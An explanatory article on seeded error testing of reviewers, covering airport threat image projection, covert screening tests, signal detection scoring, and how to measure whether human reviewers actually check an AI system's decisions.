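# Seeded errors as tests of reviewer vigilance

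## What seeded test items are and why reviewers need testing

A seeded item is a case that a tester knows to be flawed and places in a reviewer's ordinary work to see whether the reviewer rejects it. The reviewer can be anyone whose job is to check a stream of cases and reject the bad ones, such as an airport screener watching X-ray images of bags, an auditor reading invoices, or an official who signs off on an AI system's decisions. A flawed item might be a bag with a gun in it or an invoice that nobody should pay. The best-studied version of the method is threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts images of prohibited items into the X-ray images airport screeners are inspecting and records their responses.

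Other ways of checking reviewers resemble seeded testing. One is the announced exam. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners take an annual proficiency review, partly on a computer away from the checkpoint and partly in a realistic but inactive setting such as an unused lane. Anyone who fails a component two or, in some cases, three times can lose the job. An exam measures what people can do when they know they are being tested. It also has an unnatural mix of cases. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, planned a thirty-image exam for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in which half the images held a threat, and they warned that so many threats could change how readily screeners raise an alarm. They still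 wanted the exam because every screener would see the same images and supervisors could not influence the answers, as they sometimes do at a working machine.

In a covert test, an undercover tester tries to get a real prohibited item, or a false application, through a live process. The TSA runs roughly 6,500 a year, according to GAO. Unlike a projected image, a covert test can check the whole checkpoint, including the pat-down and the hand search, but it yields few results per person. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from one European airport, which included about 1.2 million TIP events and just under 1,200 covert tests at the X-ray positions.

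An organisation can also reopen a sample of past decisions. This finds real errors, but few when errors are rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is flawed and the reviewer misses a fifth of those. There is then about one undetected error in every 50,000 cases, and a checker who reopens 1,000 cases at random has about a one-in-fifty chance of reopening one that contains an undetected error. The checker may also miss the error. With a seeded item, the tester knows the right answer from the start. The programme itself need not be secret. The screeners at the European airport knew that TIP was monitoring them, but not which bag would carry the next image.

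### One TIP event from start to finish

Buser and colleagues describe the routine at that airport. Each screener logs in to the X-ray machine with a personal ID and works a turn of about twenty minutes. On about one bag in 34, the software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a threat, called a fictional threat item, at a random position in the image of the passenger's bag. The library for each type of machine held about 1,000 of these pictures, with four views of each object, and more than half showed bombs.

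A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and a message appears at once. If the item was a projected image, the message confirms this, the image disappears, and the screener has to inspect the bag again, since the passenger may have packed a real threat. If there was no projection, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a screener who doesn't respond to a projected image within a set time gets a message that they missed it.

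The message "no projection" should worry the screener most, because it means that whatever prompted the alarm is really in the bag. Screeners who meet threats only as projections may come to read the message as a sign that the bag is harmless, which is one reason Buser and colleagues give for keeping covert tests alongside TIP.

Cormier and Fobes wanted the log entry for each inserted image to record the operator's ID and login time, the bag's number, whether the image contained a threat, the operator's decision, and the times when the image appeared and the operator resolved it. Airports use these entries to calculate each screener's hit rate, often over six months. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports under European Union rules, a screener whose rate falls below the minimum must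 take remedial training and pass an image test before returning to the machine. The rate's usefulness depends on how convincing the projected images look.

### Why ordinary work reveals so little

Without the projections, a screener's record would be nearly empty. If a reviewer handles 200 cases a day and one in 10,000 is flawed, a flawed case turns up about once in fifty working days, or four or five times a year. A reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 99.99% of the time, and a supervisor who counts one rejection in a year cannot tell whether the reviewer was inattentive or had only one flawed case to find.

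Misses also seldom come to light. A passenger who forgot a knife in a rucksack may carry it through the checkpoint without anyone noticing. An applicant may never complain after an AI system wrongly rejects them and a reviewer approves the decision. Reviewers do find out about false alarms, because someone has to spend time opening the bag. They therefore get more feedback about their false alarms than about their misses.

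Cormier and Fobes used laboratory research to predict how this would affect screeners, in a trial plan that had no airport results. They argued that people keep their ability to recognise patterns fairly well without practice but easily forget the procedure for examining a complicated image. They also expected screeners to grow reluctant to report threats over time, because nearly every report turns out to be a false alarm, often with unpleasant consequences. Attention, they added, declines during a shift, sometimes within the first hour. Riz à Porta and colleagues add that real threats are too rare to give screeners regular feedback on their performance, and that TIP provides this feedback as a by-product of the test.

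### The terms for scoring a reviewer

Suppose that two reviewers each go through the same 1,000 items, of which 100 are flawed and 900 sound. The counts are invented.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items rejected (hits) | 80 | 56 |
| Flawed items passed (misses) | 20 | 44 |
| Sound items rejected (false alarms) | 45 | 9 |
| Sound items passed | 855 | 891 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 56% |
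| Miss rate | 20% | 44% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Share of all decisions that were right | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.49 | 2.48 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.40 | 1.09 |

The hit rate is the share of flawed items that a reviewer rejects, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer lets through, so the two add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of *sound* items that the reviewer rejects. People often confuse it with the share of rejections that are wrong, which is usually much larger. For example, Reviewer A rejected 125 items and was wrong about 45 of them, or 36%, but had a false alarm rate of only 5%.

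Reviewer B missed more than twice as many flawed items as A but still made more correct decisions overall, because most items in the batch were sound. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless here. The hit rate alone misleads in the other direction, since a reviewer can reach 100% by rejecting every item.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which models how people pick out a faint signal against a noisy background. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Sound items give little on average and flawed items more, but the amount varies within each group, forming two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The reviewer rejects any item whose evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well the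 reviewer tells flawed items from sound ones, regardless of how readily they reject items.

Both follow from the two rates. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has the proportion p below it. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

For Reviewer A, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645, which gives a d′ of 2.49. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one means that the reviewer is reluctant to reject. (Cormier and Fobes print the same formulas with opposite signs because their table of z values is reversed.) They put d′ between 0.5 and 2.0 in most applications, so both reviewers are good. They are also equally good, but B needs more evidence before rejecting anything.

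More training in what a flaw looks like is therefore unlikely to reduce B's 44 misses, because B already sees the difference. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of laboratory research on watchkeeping, suggests that when people detect fewer signals during a long watch, the cause is often that they, like B, apply a stricter criterion, perhaps because they learn how rare signals are. Sensitivity seems to drop only in very demanding tasks.

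Real screeners differ in the same way. Hofer and Schwaninger followed 333 cabin-baggage screeners for seven months and found that individual screeners' alarm rates on bags without a projection ranged from 0% to 19%. These are not false alarm rates, because an alarm on an ordinary bag may be correct. Buser and colleagues note that many such alarms concern oversized liquids or laptops that the passenger did not take out. False alarms can be measured in checked-baggage screening. The operators there often sit apart from the passengers and never see whose bag is whose, so the software can show them images of entire bags that do not exist, including harmless ones, and count how many of the harmless ones they reject.

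The prevalence effect is the rise in the miss rate when flawed items become rare. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute it to a shift in response tendency, in which people who rarely see flaws start to require more evidence of one. Seeding makes flawed items less rare, so the test changes some of what it measures.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It becomes a risk wherever a person stops doing a task and starts supervising a system that does it. The National Academies traced this change across industry, air traffic control and medicine well before the present generation of AI. An override is a human decision to reject or change what an AI system decided or recommended. A low override rate, like a screener's low alarm count, is hard to interpret because the system may be excellent or reviewers may not be checking its output.

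When a machine and a person check items in turn, the figure that matters is the end-to-end miss rate, the share of seeded items that get past both. The CTX 5000, the scanner in the FAA trial, examined checked bags for explosives by itself and showed the operator only those that set off its alarm. If such a machine flags 90% of bombs and operators confirm 80% of those, the two together stop 72%, so the end-to-end miss rate is 28%, higher than the miss rate of either layer alone.

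A score is reliable if the same reviewer gets much the same result on a second set of items, and valid if it reflects the reviewer's performance on real errors.

### From radar screens to baggage

Systematic study of the problem began in the Second World War. British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that revealed German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a simulated radar display, the Clock Test, and had people watch it for two hours. According to the National Academies' summary of his results, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and declined more slowly after that. Later experiments repeated the finding many times and also showed that people detect a larger share of signals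 when signals are more frequent.

In 1964 the British psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote that people had often suggested making radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient by mixing artificial signals in with the real ones.

Airports took up the idea once X-ray machines had computers that could draw the signal. In the Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990, the US Congress told the FAA to work on the human side of screening. The FAA set up a programme to train and evaluate screeners, and InVision changed the software of its CTX 5000 so that the machine could insert threat images into the flow of bags. Cormier and Fobes planned trials for 1996 at San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila, with only 10 to 15 newly trained screeners in the main phase. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that by June 2000 PerkinElmer, Rapiscan and Heimann were all to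 supply X-ray machines with threat image projection (TIP). The software could add a fake item to the image of a real bag or insert an image of an entire fake bag, and it would record each screener's responses.

The tracking went beyond what Broadbent had described. His artificial signals were meant to make the watchkeeper more efficient. The FAA wanted TIP to do that and also to help supervisors identify who could do the job.

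## Deciding what the test should measure

The FAA had two aims for TIP, to measure vigilance and to raise it. Anyone who seeds errors in a reviewer's work has the same two aims and has to decide early which comes first, because they call for different tests. To measure vigilance, a tester wants conditions close to ordinary work, with few seeded items, no warning, equal difficulty for everyone and no feedback until the test is over. To raise it, the tester wants many items, an immediate message after each miss and extra practice on whatever each person tends to overlook. But each message changes the reviewer a little, so an average over fifty items doesn't describe the reviewer's vigilance at either the start or the end of the test.

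US airports have this difficulty with their covert tests. GAO wrote in April 2019 that testers usually finish by meeting the officers and their supervisors, going through what went right or wrong, and reporting failures so that the airport can schedule retraining. Federal law bars an officer who fails from that screening task until the retraining is complete, so the programme improves the workforce that it is measuring. Inspection, one of the two TSA offices that ran covert tests, partly addressed this by excluding results from any officer it had already tested with the same item. A seeding programme could likewise score only a reviewer's first encounter with each type of flaw, or measure without feedback for a short period before the training and again after it. At an X-ray machine, the tester can withhold only the messages about misses, because the screener needs the message after a hit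 to return to the real bag.

Who runs the test also matters. The other office, Security Operations, had airports test their own officers and reported the detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of performance. In 2015 a contractor repeated the airports' tests and the officers did worse, so TSA began sending headquarters teams to run the same scenarios. GAO compared the two sets of results, using about 15,600 tests from October 2016 to March 2018. The results for checked baggage agreed within TSA's limit, but at checkpoints the airport-run tests showed higher detection in all three half-year periods, by more than the limit. GAO's staff also watched 22 of these tests, and officers passed every airport-run test they watched but failed "numerous" headquarters-run ones.

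Part of the gap probably arose because officers realised they were being tested. Differences between the bags may also explain some of it, since about 80 local teams built their own threat items, partly from materials they bought themselves, and a bag's difficulty depends on how it is packed. A tester from outside the unit who uses identical items everywhere avoids much of this.

### One reviewer, a team or the whole chain

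The two TSA offices also tested different things. Security Operations looked only at whether officers followed the standard procedures. Inspection looked for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including the procedures and the machines. An officer who follows a poor procedure perfectly can therefore pass the Security Operations test, while the same bomb gets through in the Inspection test.

Testing the whole chain takes fewer items than testing each person in it. For one scenario in fiscal year 2016, Inspection ran 280 tests at larger airports to see whether certain explosive devices in carry-on bags could evade detection. If the results came from a simple random sample, they would be enough to estimate the national rate to within about six percentage points. But they would provide almost no information about any single officer, who might have been tested only once.

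A test can also measure a team. At a security checkpoint, one officer may spot something on the X-ray screen and another then has to find it in the bag. A false image projected onto the screen cannot test the search, so a team test needs a physical object or, in office work, a complete false case that can pass from desk to desk.

The choice should depend on what the organisation would do with a bad result. If it would retrain or reassign individuals, it needs a score for each person. If it wants to know whether the process is safe enough to run, it needs a result for the whole chain, with a record of where each item got through. That record is hard to get right. After each failure, Security Operations' testers had to decide whether the officer lacked knowledge, lacked skill or gave the procedure too little importance. The headquarters testers GAO observed told it that they chose one of the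 three by default after ruling out the others. A cause recorded that way doesn't reliably show what training an officer needs.

### Noticing, rejecting or stopping

Suppose an official reviews benefit applications after an AI system has recommended a decision on each. She may notice that an applicant's stated income is wrong but approve the application anyway because the queue is long. Or she may reject it, and a colleague may later resubmit it with the same figure. Of 100 seeded errors, reviewers might notice 90 and reject 80, and only 70 of those rejections might last.

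The hit rate, as defined earlier, is the 80. The gap between 90 and 80 has little to do with how well reviewers spot flaws, so training them to spot more would not close it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that an organisation can keep human review in name while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to make it work. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new data, but a test can check the claim. If reviewers can record doubts about items they approve, the tester can count the errors they notice separately from the errors they reject.

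TIP measures only whether officers press the button. Security Operations required more, counting a detection only when officers recognised the threat item and kept it out of the secure part of the airport.

### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

An organisation that watches the override rate instead of seeding errors can't tell from that rate alone whether the AI is making fewer errors or reviewers are catching a smaller share of them. If reviewers never reject a correct decision, the override rate is the AI's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' hit rate, so a fall in either could take it from 4% to 1%. The figures below are invented, and each row covers 10,000 decisions.

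| | AI errors | Errors overridden | Errors let through | Override rate | Expected hits on 100 seeded errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 (5%) | 400 | 100 | 4% | 80 |
| The AI improved | 125 (1.25%) | 100 | 25 | 1% | 80 |
| Reviewers stopped checking | 500 (5%) | 100 | 400 | 1% | 20 |

The number of errors that reach the public has either fallen to a quarter of what it was or quadrupled, and the override log looks the same in both cases. The error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch can also fall together. If errors halve to 2.5% and reviewers catch 40% of them, the override rate is again 1%, and 150 errors get through.

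Ten seeded items would usually be enough to tell a hit rate of 80% from one of 20%. With 100 items the difference is plain, because chance would seldom move the count in either case by more than about eight. Finer distinctions need the larger number, and even then a reviewer who rejects 80 of 100 might have a true hit rate anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

Dividing the override rate by the hit rate on seeded errors also gives an estimate of the AI's error rate. With an override rate of 1%, a hit rate of 80% implies an error rate of 1.25%, and a hit rate of 20% implies 5%. The estimate works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the hit rate comes out too high and the estimated error rate too low, which makes both the reviewers and the AI look better than they are. False alarms also distort the estimate. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects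 one decision in a hundred at random also has an override rate of 1%, but he would reject only about one of the 100 seeded errors, along with about one in a hundred sound items.

Kasneci and Kasneci call the mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much they should "calibration debt". They suggest that it grows through repeated satisfactory use, since severe failures may be too rare to correct it. An override rate measures only how much people rely on the system. Finding out how much they should rely on it requires a set of known errors or an independent recheck of past decisions.

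### Where the seeded item enters the process

The benefits office might also use a filter, software that checks every application and sends the suspicious ones to staff. A tester could insert a false case at several points in this process, and what the result means depends on where the case is inserted.

A false application submitted through the public website enters the process before the filter, so it tests the filter, the handover to staff, the person who reads the case and whatever happens after a rejection. But staff see the application only if the filter flags it, so if the filter is poor, the test provides little information about the staff.

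An item placed directly in the queue of flagged cases bypasses the filter and tests only the staff. This is cheaper and gives many results per person. TIP works this way, so it doesn't test whether the X-ray machine would have shown a real threat clearly. Reviewers of flagged cases know that the software found something suspicious in each one, so they may look harder than they would at an ordinary case.

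A tester can also seed **a false AI recommendation**, for example by displaying "approve" beside an application that contains an obvious contradiction. This directly measures automation bias, because it tests whether the reviewer checks the advice or follows it. The cleanest design shows the same flawed applications to similar reviewers with and without the recommendation. If they reject 80% without it and 50% with it, following the AI accounts for the difference. The test should also include sound applications marked "reject", to see whether reviewers catch errors that would hurt deserving applicants.

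### Working out the end-to-end miss rate

Now suppose that seeding before and after the filter has given the same rates as in the baggage-scanner example, 90% for the filter and 80% for staff, and that staff also review a random 1% of the applications that the filter passed. Out of 1,000 flawed applications:

- the filter flags 900, and staff catch 720 of them and miss 180;
- the filter passes 100, of which staff sample one, and they have an 80% chance of catching it;
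- about 279 get through, so the end-to-end miss rate is about 28%.

As a formula, with *f* for the share of flaws that the filter flags, *h* for the reviewers' hit rate and *s* for the share of unflagged items that they sample,

end-to-end miss rate = 1 − *h* × [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*]

The formula makes it easy to compare repairs.

| Change to the process | End-to-end miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
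| Sample 10% of unflagged items instead of 1% | 27.2% |
| Filter flags 95% of flaws instead of 90% | 24.0% |
| Staff catch 90% of what they see instead of 80% | 18.9% |

Halving the staff's misses helps more than twice as much as halving the filter's. Sampling catches very few flaws. It is useful for showing what kinds of case the filter lets through, but it is a weak test even of that when flaws are rare. To test how well staff handle sampled cases, a tester should put seeded items directly into the sample, because it would take 1,000 false applications submitted in the usual way to get one into it.

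The formula assumes that staff are equally good at both kinds of case. They are probably worse at the unflagged ones, because they have had no warning and the flaws the software missed may be subtle. The difference is negligible with a 1% sample, but it would matter if the organisation reviewed everything by hand. Full review would cut the miss rate to 20% if staff caught 80% of the flaws in both kinds of case, but only to 24% if they caught 40% of those in unflagged cases.

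### What undercover testers have found

The calculation also treats every rejection as final, but real processes can reverse rejections. For GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), investigators applied for subsidised health insurance for fictitious people through the federal marketplace behind HealthCare.gov. In October 2024 they submitted four applications, two through the website and two by telephone through insurance brokers, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. All four applicants received fully subsidised cover for November and December, at a combined cost of about $2,350 a month.

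Automated checks had raised a problem with all four applications. Both website applicants failed the online identity check, which asks questions based on a person's credit report, because invented people have no credit report. The marketplace then cleared both applicants after accepting forged documents. The brokers' software flagged the other two applicants' Social Security numbers as unverified, at a time when new rules required verifiable ones. Both brokers called the marketplace's call centre, and the applications went through with the invalid numbers. GAO also received a notice confirming one applicant's income from documents it had never sent. The automated checks would score four out of four on noticing a problem, but the whole process would score zero on stopping the applications.

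For 2025 the investigators used 20 invented applicants, including the original four. The marketplace approved 19, and in September 18 still had cover, costing over $10,000 a month. The investigators abandoned one application because the broker stopped responding, which is hardly a detection. The marketplace cancelled another applicant's cover for lack of proof of citizenship, which was a real but late rejection. A tester should decide beforehand how to count unfinished cases and how long to wait for late rejections. GAO calls the findings preliminary and warns against generalising from them, though they resemble its results for 2014 to 2016. The test also could not measure the false alarm rate, because every applicant was invented.

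Airport results are harder to judge, because the government classifies most of them. The latest round of tests led to a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general on 1 November 2025. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, investigators tried to get simulated weapons and explosives past screeners and raised serious concerns, including whether a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on had outpaced the scanners' ability to find threats in footwear. Retraining screeners would not fix that problem. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them leaders of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), and by March 2026 the TSA had still not sent the inspector general the required response. Neither CBS News nor the public summary in the inspector general's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening*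 (2022) gives a failure rate, though the summary reports faults in screeners' performance, procedures and equipment.

The figures people quote come from leaks about earlier rounds. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, cited a source who put the failure rate above half and, when asked if it was 80%, said that was "in the ballpark". Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported that testers got through in 67 of 70 attempts. Officials confirmed that figure to CNN (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015).

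The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that the testers were auditors with no specialised training, who used various concealment methods at airports of different sizes (Naylor, 2015, for NPR), so beating the checkpoints didn't take experts. Roth blamed technology and procedures as well as human error, and the 2015 audit also covered the software that looks for hidden objects in body-scanner images, according to *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016). The 95% miss rate therefore applies to the whole screening process, against the methods the auditors chose, and not just to the person at the X-ray screen. A fall from 95% to about 80% might reflect better screening, as Kerley and Cook's source believed, or easier tests, and outsiders can't tell which because the scenarios are secret.

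The published numbers for federal office buildings are clearer. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports that in 2024 its investigators tried to bring a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife into 14 buildings, and guards found the item in 14 of 27 attempts. The agency responsible for the guards got about the same result in nearly 500 covert tests of its own between 2020 and 2023, whereas airports' tests of their own checkpoints had not matched outsiders' results. But the agency recorded its tests inconsistently, without a specific cause for each failure, so it could not use them to improve detection. GAO's recommendations to correct this were still open in May 2026.

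## Making flawed items that resemble real errors

Testers can reuse real errors, introduce errors into sound cases, or invent flawed cases. The choice of method affects how hard the flaws are to spot compared with real errors.

### Replaying, altering or inventing cases

Replaying real errors saves an organisation from having to invent them. Researchers did this when they inserted mammograms with known outcomes into the daily work of a Boston clinic. But an organisation can replay only the errors that somebody found, and those tend to be the easier ones. Accounting researchers have the same difficulty. According to *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, two decades of studies of real errors drew mainly on those that auditors had detected and recorded in their files, so the studies largely leave out errors that every auditor overlooked.

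Replaying errors that reviewers have already caught can overstate their hit rate. Suppose half of an office's errors are easy to spot and half are hard, and reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Of 100 errors they catch 45 easy and 15 hard, so their true hit rate is 60%. But three-quarters of the caught errors are easy, so if the tester replays them, the same reviewers will catch 75%. Replaying errors that reviewers missed and that came to light later, through complaints or appeals, has the opposite effect. If all the missed errors came to light, seven-eighths of them would be hard, and reviewers would catch about 38% in a replay. Mixing the two archives in the right proportions would give 60% again, but the tester would need to know how many errors get through, which is what the test is meant to measure.

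Testers can also make a flawed item by adding one flaw to a sound real case. They then know exactly what is wrong and can use the original as a matching sound item. TIP works this way, adding an image of a threat to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. However, reviewers may be able to tell that the case was altered, and the original may contain an error nobody has noticed.

An invented case can contain a flaw that the organisation has never seen, such as a new kind of bomb or fraud, and it exposes no real person's data. But it is hard to give an invented person a past. GAO's fictitious insurance applicants failed the online identity check because they had no credit report, but the same check might still admit a thief using a stolen identity. Invented cases can therefore make a process look better than it is. A sensible compromise is to learn from the archive what kinds of error occur, then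 produce more of each kind by altering sound cases.

### Projected threats and prepared images

One of the two methods airports use to make a threat image is to project a threat onto the X-ray image of a passenger's own bag, as in the routine at the European airport. The result is called a *fictional threat image*. To keep the threat from looking inserted, the software has to adjust its colour and brightness for the material and density of everything that overlaps with it, and sharpen its edges as much as the X-ray machine sharpens those of the bag.

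Nobody sees the merged image before the screener does. The defence technology company QinetiQ creates the threat items for cabin baggage in the UK and reviews each new image library for quality and consistency on the regulator's behalf, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. Reviewers can reject a poor picture of a gun, but they can't foresee where the software will put the gun in a passenger's bag.

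A *combined threat image* is a complete picture of a bag with the threat inside. An expert can inspect each image beforehand and discard any that look wrong, and the tester can keep the same bag without the threat as a sound item. For the checked-baggage library that Hofer and Schwaninger studied, police experts chose 64 homemade bombs to represent the different types. Each bomb appeared in eight bags that screening experts had rated for difficulty, and the library also included each bag without the bomb. The total is 64 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 images (the figure in the paper is 1,028).

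Combined images also make a fairer test, because every screener who gets a given image sees the bomb in the same position in the same bag. With a projected threat, one screener may get a pistol hidden under a laptop, and another may get the same pistol on top of a jumper.

Airports can use combined images for checked baggage but not at checkpoints, because the screener must not see the luggage. Similarly, a prepared false case is safe to use in an office only if the reviewer can't check the case elsewhere. If the reviewer can look up the applicant in a second database, the tester has to add a matching record there or alter a real case instead.

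### What gives a projected image away

For their 2022 study of realism, Riz à Porta and colleagues first interviewed nine screeners about projected images that looked wrong. Five said the software sometimes positioned the threat badly. It might appear to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything around it. The researchers call the first a placement artefact and the second an alignment artefact. One or two screeners mentioned strange colours, sizes or edges, though some complaints about size were about objects that really are large, such as a machine gun. All nine said that nothing outside the image, such as a noise from the computer or a short delay, gave the projection away.

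Four of the nine also raised the problem of unrealistic scenarios, as the researchers call them. Some images looked technically perfect but showed something no attacker would do, such as laying a gun on top of a small purse.

They then had 51 other screeners rate 600 projected images, taken in summer and winter from 14 machines at one European airport. At least twelve screeners rated each image on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted a problem as present if the average rating was five or more. The software's placement of the threat made a great difference.

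| Problem that screeners saw | All images | Threat in a bag | Threat among loose items in a tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement artefact | 17% | 3% | 37% |
| Alignment artefact | 15% | 6% | 25% |
| Either artefact | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| Any of these | 34% | 8% | 65% |

A fake bomb is easy to add convincingly to an X-ray image of a packed bag, because the image often doesn't show which object is above another, so almost any position is plausible. In a tray holding only a wallet and a belt, the bomb would be easy to see.

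These screeners had spent an hour learning about artefacts and could press a button to put a red frame around the threat. Before rating specific faults, they judged each image overall and said only 14% looked artificial. The 24% is therefore probably higher than the share of images that would look fake to a busy screener. But the ratings can't capture cues that people use unconsciously, and screeners who have rarely seen a real bomb on an X-ray may not know when the colour of a projected one is wrong.

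Ratings also don't show whether odd-looking threats are easier to find. To measure that, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same 600 images to 83 screeners who had not taken part in the earlier study. Each screener judged a quarter of the threat images, mixed with three times as many images without a threat, and about 20 screeners judged each threat.

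Poor alignment made threats easier to find, but poor placement had no measurable effect. The researchers suggest that an unusual angle draws attention before a screener has identified the object. A screener can notice that an object passes through a shoe only after picking it out as a separate object, and by then has probably recognised it as a threat.

The effect of alignment was small. Each extra point on the seven-point alignment scale lowered the miss rate by about 3 percentage points. Images with the artefact scored 2.17 points higher on average than images without it, which corresponds to a miss rate about 6.5 percentage points lower. Only about one image in six had the artefact, so removing it everywhere would raise the airport's miss rate by about 1.1 percentage points, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

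This estimate depends on a statistical model, because the researchers used images the airport's software had already produced and did not vary the angle themselves. Misaligned threats appear mostly in simple trays, where threats are easy to find anyway, so the model has to separate the effect of the angle from that of the tray. The machines also gave only one view of each bag, so the result may not hold for newer scanners that produce several views or a 3D image. Riz à Porta and colleagues add that screeners who relied on odd angles alone would find only about one threat in six, whereas the airport's screeners found 88%. The screeners must therefore have looked for other signs too, but they may still have used odd angles when they were present.

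Unlikely hiding places inflate the detection rate more than misalignment does. Leaving out the images of simple baggage lowered the rate by about 10 points, roughly nine times the effect of removing the misalignment. An attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag, so an airport that reports an 88% hit rate may be overstating how well its screeners would detect a real attempt, even if every projected image looked flawless.

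The remedy is to project more threats into full bags. Only 6% of images of at least medium complexity contained artefacts, compared with 24% of all images. The software can estimate complexity from the share of the bag's pixels that are very dark and the amount of fine detail in the image, but the measure needs calibrating for each type of machine. Some threats should still appear in trays, because screeners who never saw one there might stop checking trays carefully.

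An altered benefit application can look artificial in two ways. The altered entry may not match the rest of the form, for example if an income is rounded to the nearest hundred when every other amount has decimals. The entry may also be implausible, for example if an applicant declares a banker's salary on a form for low-income families.

To check whether editing leaves traces, a tester can make harmless changes to some correct files, such as replacing one correct figure with another, and ask colleagues which files were edited. If half the files are edited and colleagues guess right much more than half the time, the editing is detectable. The live test should also include files with harmless changes, because otherwise a reviewer could do well by rejecting anything that looks edited.

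### Setting the difficulty

People are not good at guessing what makes an item hard. *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance* (Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues, 2008) found that bag size hardly affected whether airport screeners missed a threat, though European aviation officials had wondered whether larger bags hid threats better. Its first analysis covered 16,329 projected threats from one large airport. Screeners were much more likely to miss a threat seen from an awkward angle, such as a gun end-on, and somewhat more likely to miss one that other objects covered. Dark, dense areas in the bag had a slight effect, and clutter and bag size had no detectable effect.

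They then built a controlled test, which shows how much work a good library takes. They began with thousands of X-ray images from a European airport. Three security supervisors removed unsuitable ones, such as images showing two bags, leaving 7,606. A second review cut these to 6,659. From that pool, they chose 1,024 bag images so that difficult angles, overlap, complexity and bag size varied independently. They projected a threat into each bag image, kept a copy without it, and tested 200 screeners at five European sites.

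The measures taken from the images accounted for about 60% of the variation in detection. Hours of computer-based training had nearly as large an effect as the threat's type and angle, and training helped most with bombs and awkward views. Difficulty therefore depends on the viewer as well as the item. An item that was hard for staff may become easy for them after a training course, so testers have to measure its difficulty again.

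The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is its miss rate across everyone who has seen it. Riz à Porta and colleagues calculated this for each stored threat from a year of the airport's records. Threats appeared 376 times on average, but some appeared as few as 29 times. If reviewers miss an item 10% of the time, 376 appearances are enough to estimate its miss rate to within about 3 percentage points, but 29 appearances only to within about 11. A small office that can't show each item hundreds of times will have to sort its items into a few broad difficulty levels and treat all the items in a level as equally hard.

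When a library is too easy, nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, and the scores stop distinguishing good reviewers from poor ones. Hofer and Schwaninger saw this among the 333 cabin-baggage screeners they followed for seven months. They compared each screener's hit rates on even-numbered and odd-numbered days. If the scores reflected lasting differences between people, the correlation between the two rates would be close to 1. It was 0.19 for one month of data and only 0.33 for all seven. Hit rates were very high and almost identical across screeners. They suspected that most screeners had reached the top of the scale during the first weeks, when they practised on the same library that the test later used.

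For the 74 checked-baggage screeners, who had the harder library of combined images and had practised on different pictures, the correlations were 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. Difficulty may not explain the whole difference, because the combined images also kept each bomb in the same bag, which reduced the noise in the scores from chance differences between bags.

The invented figures in the table below show why easy items distinguish so poorly between reviewers. Reviewer B gets half a standard deviation less evidence than reviewer A on every flawed item, and both apply the same criterion. Each judges 50 flawed items at each level of difficulty.

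| Items | A's hit rate | B's hit rate | Expected gap in hits | Typical chance variation in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 94% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 80% | 63% | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Hard | 20% | 9% | 5.5 | 3.5 |

On easy items, chance shifts the gap between the reviewers' scores by about as much as the real difference between them, so B would often tie with A or beat her. The tester would need more than three times as many easy items as medium ones to separate the two equally well. Very hard items are also less efficient than medium ones, because both reviewers miss most of them.

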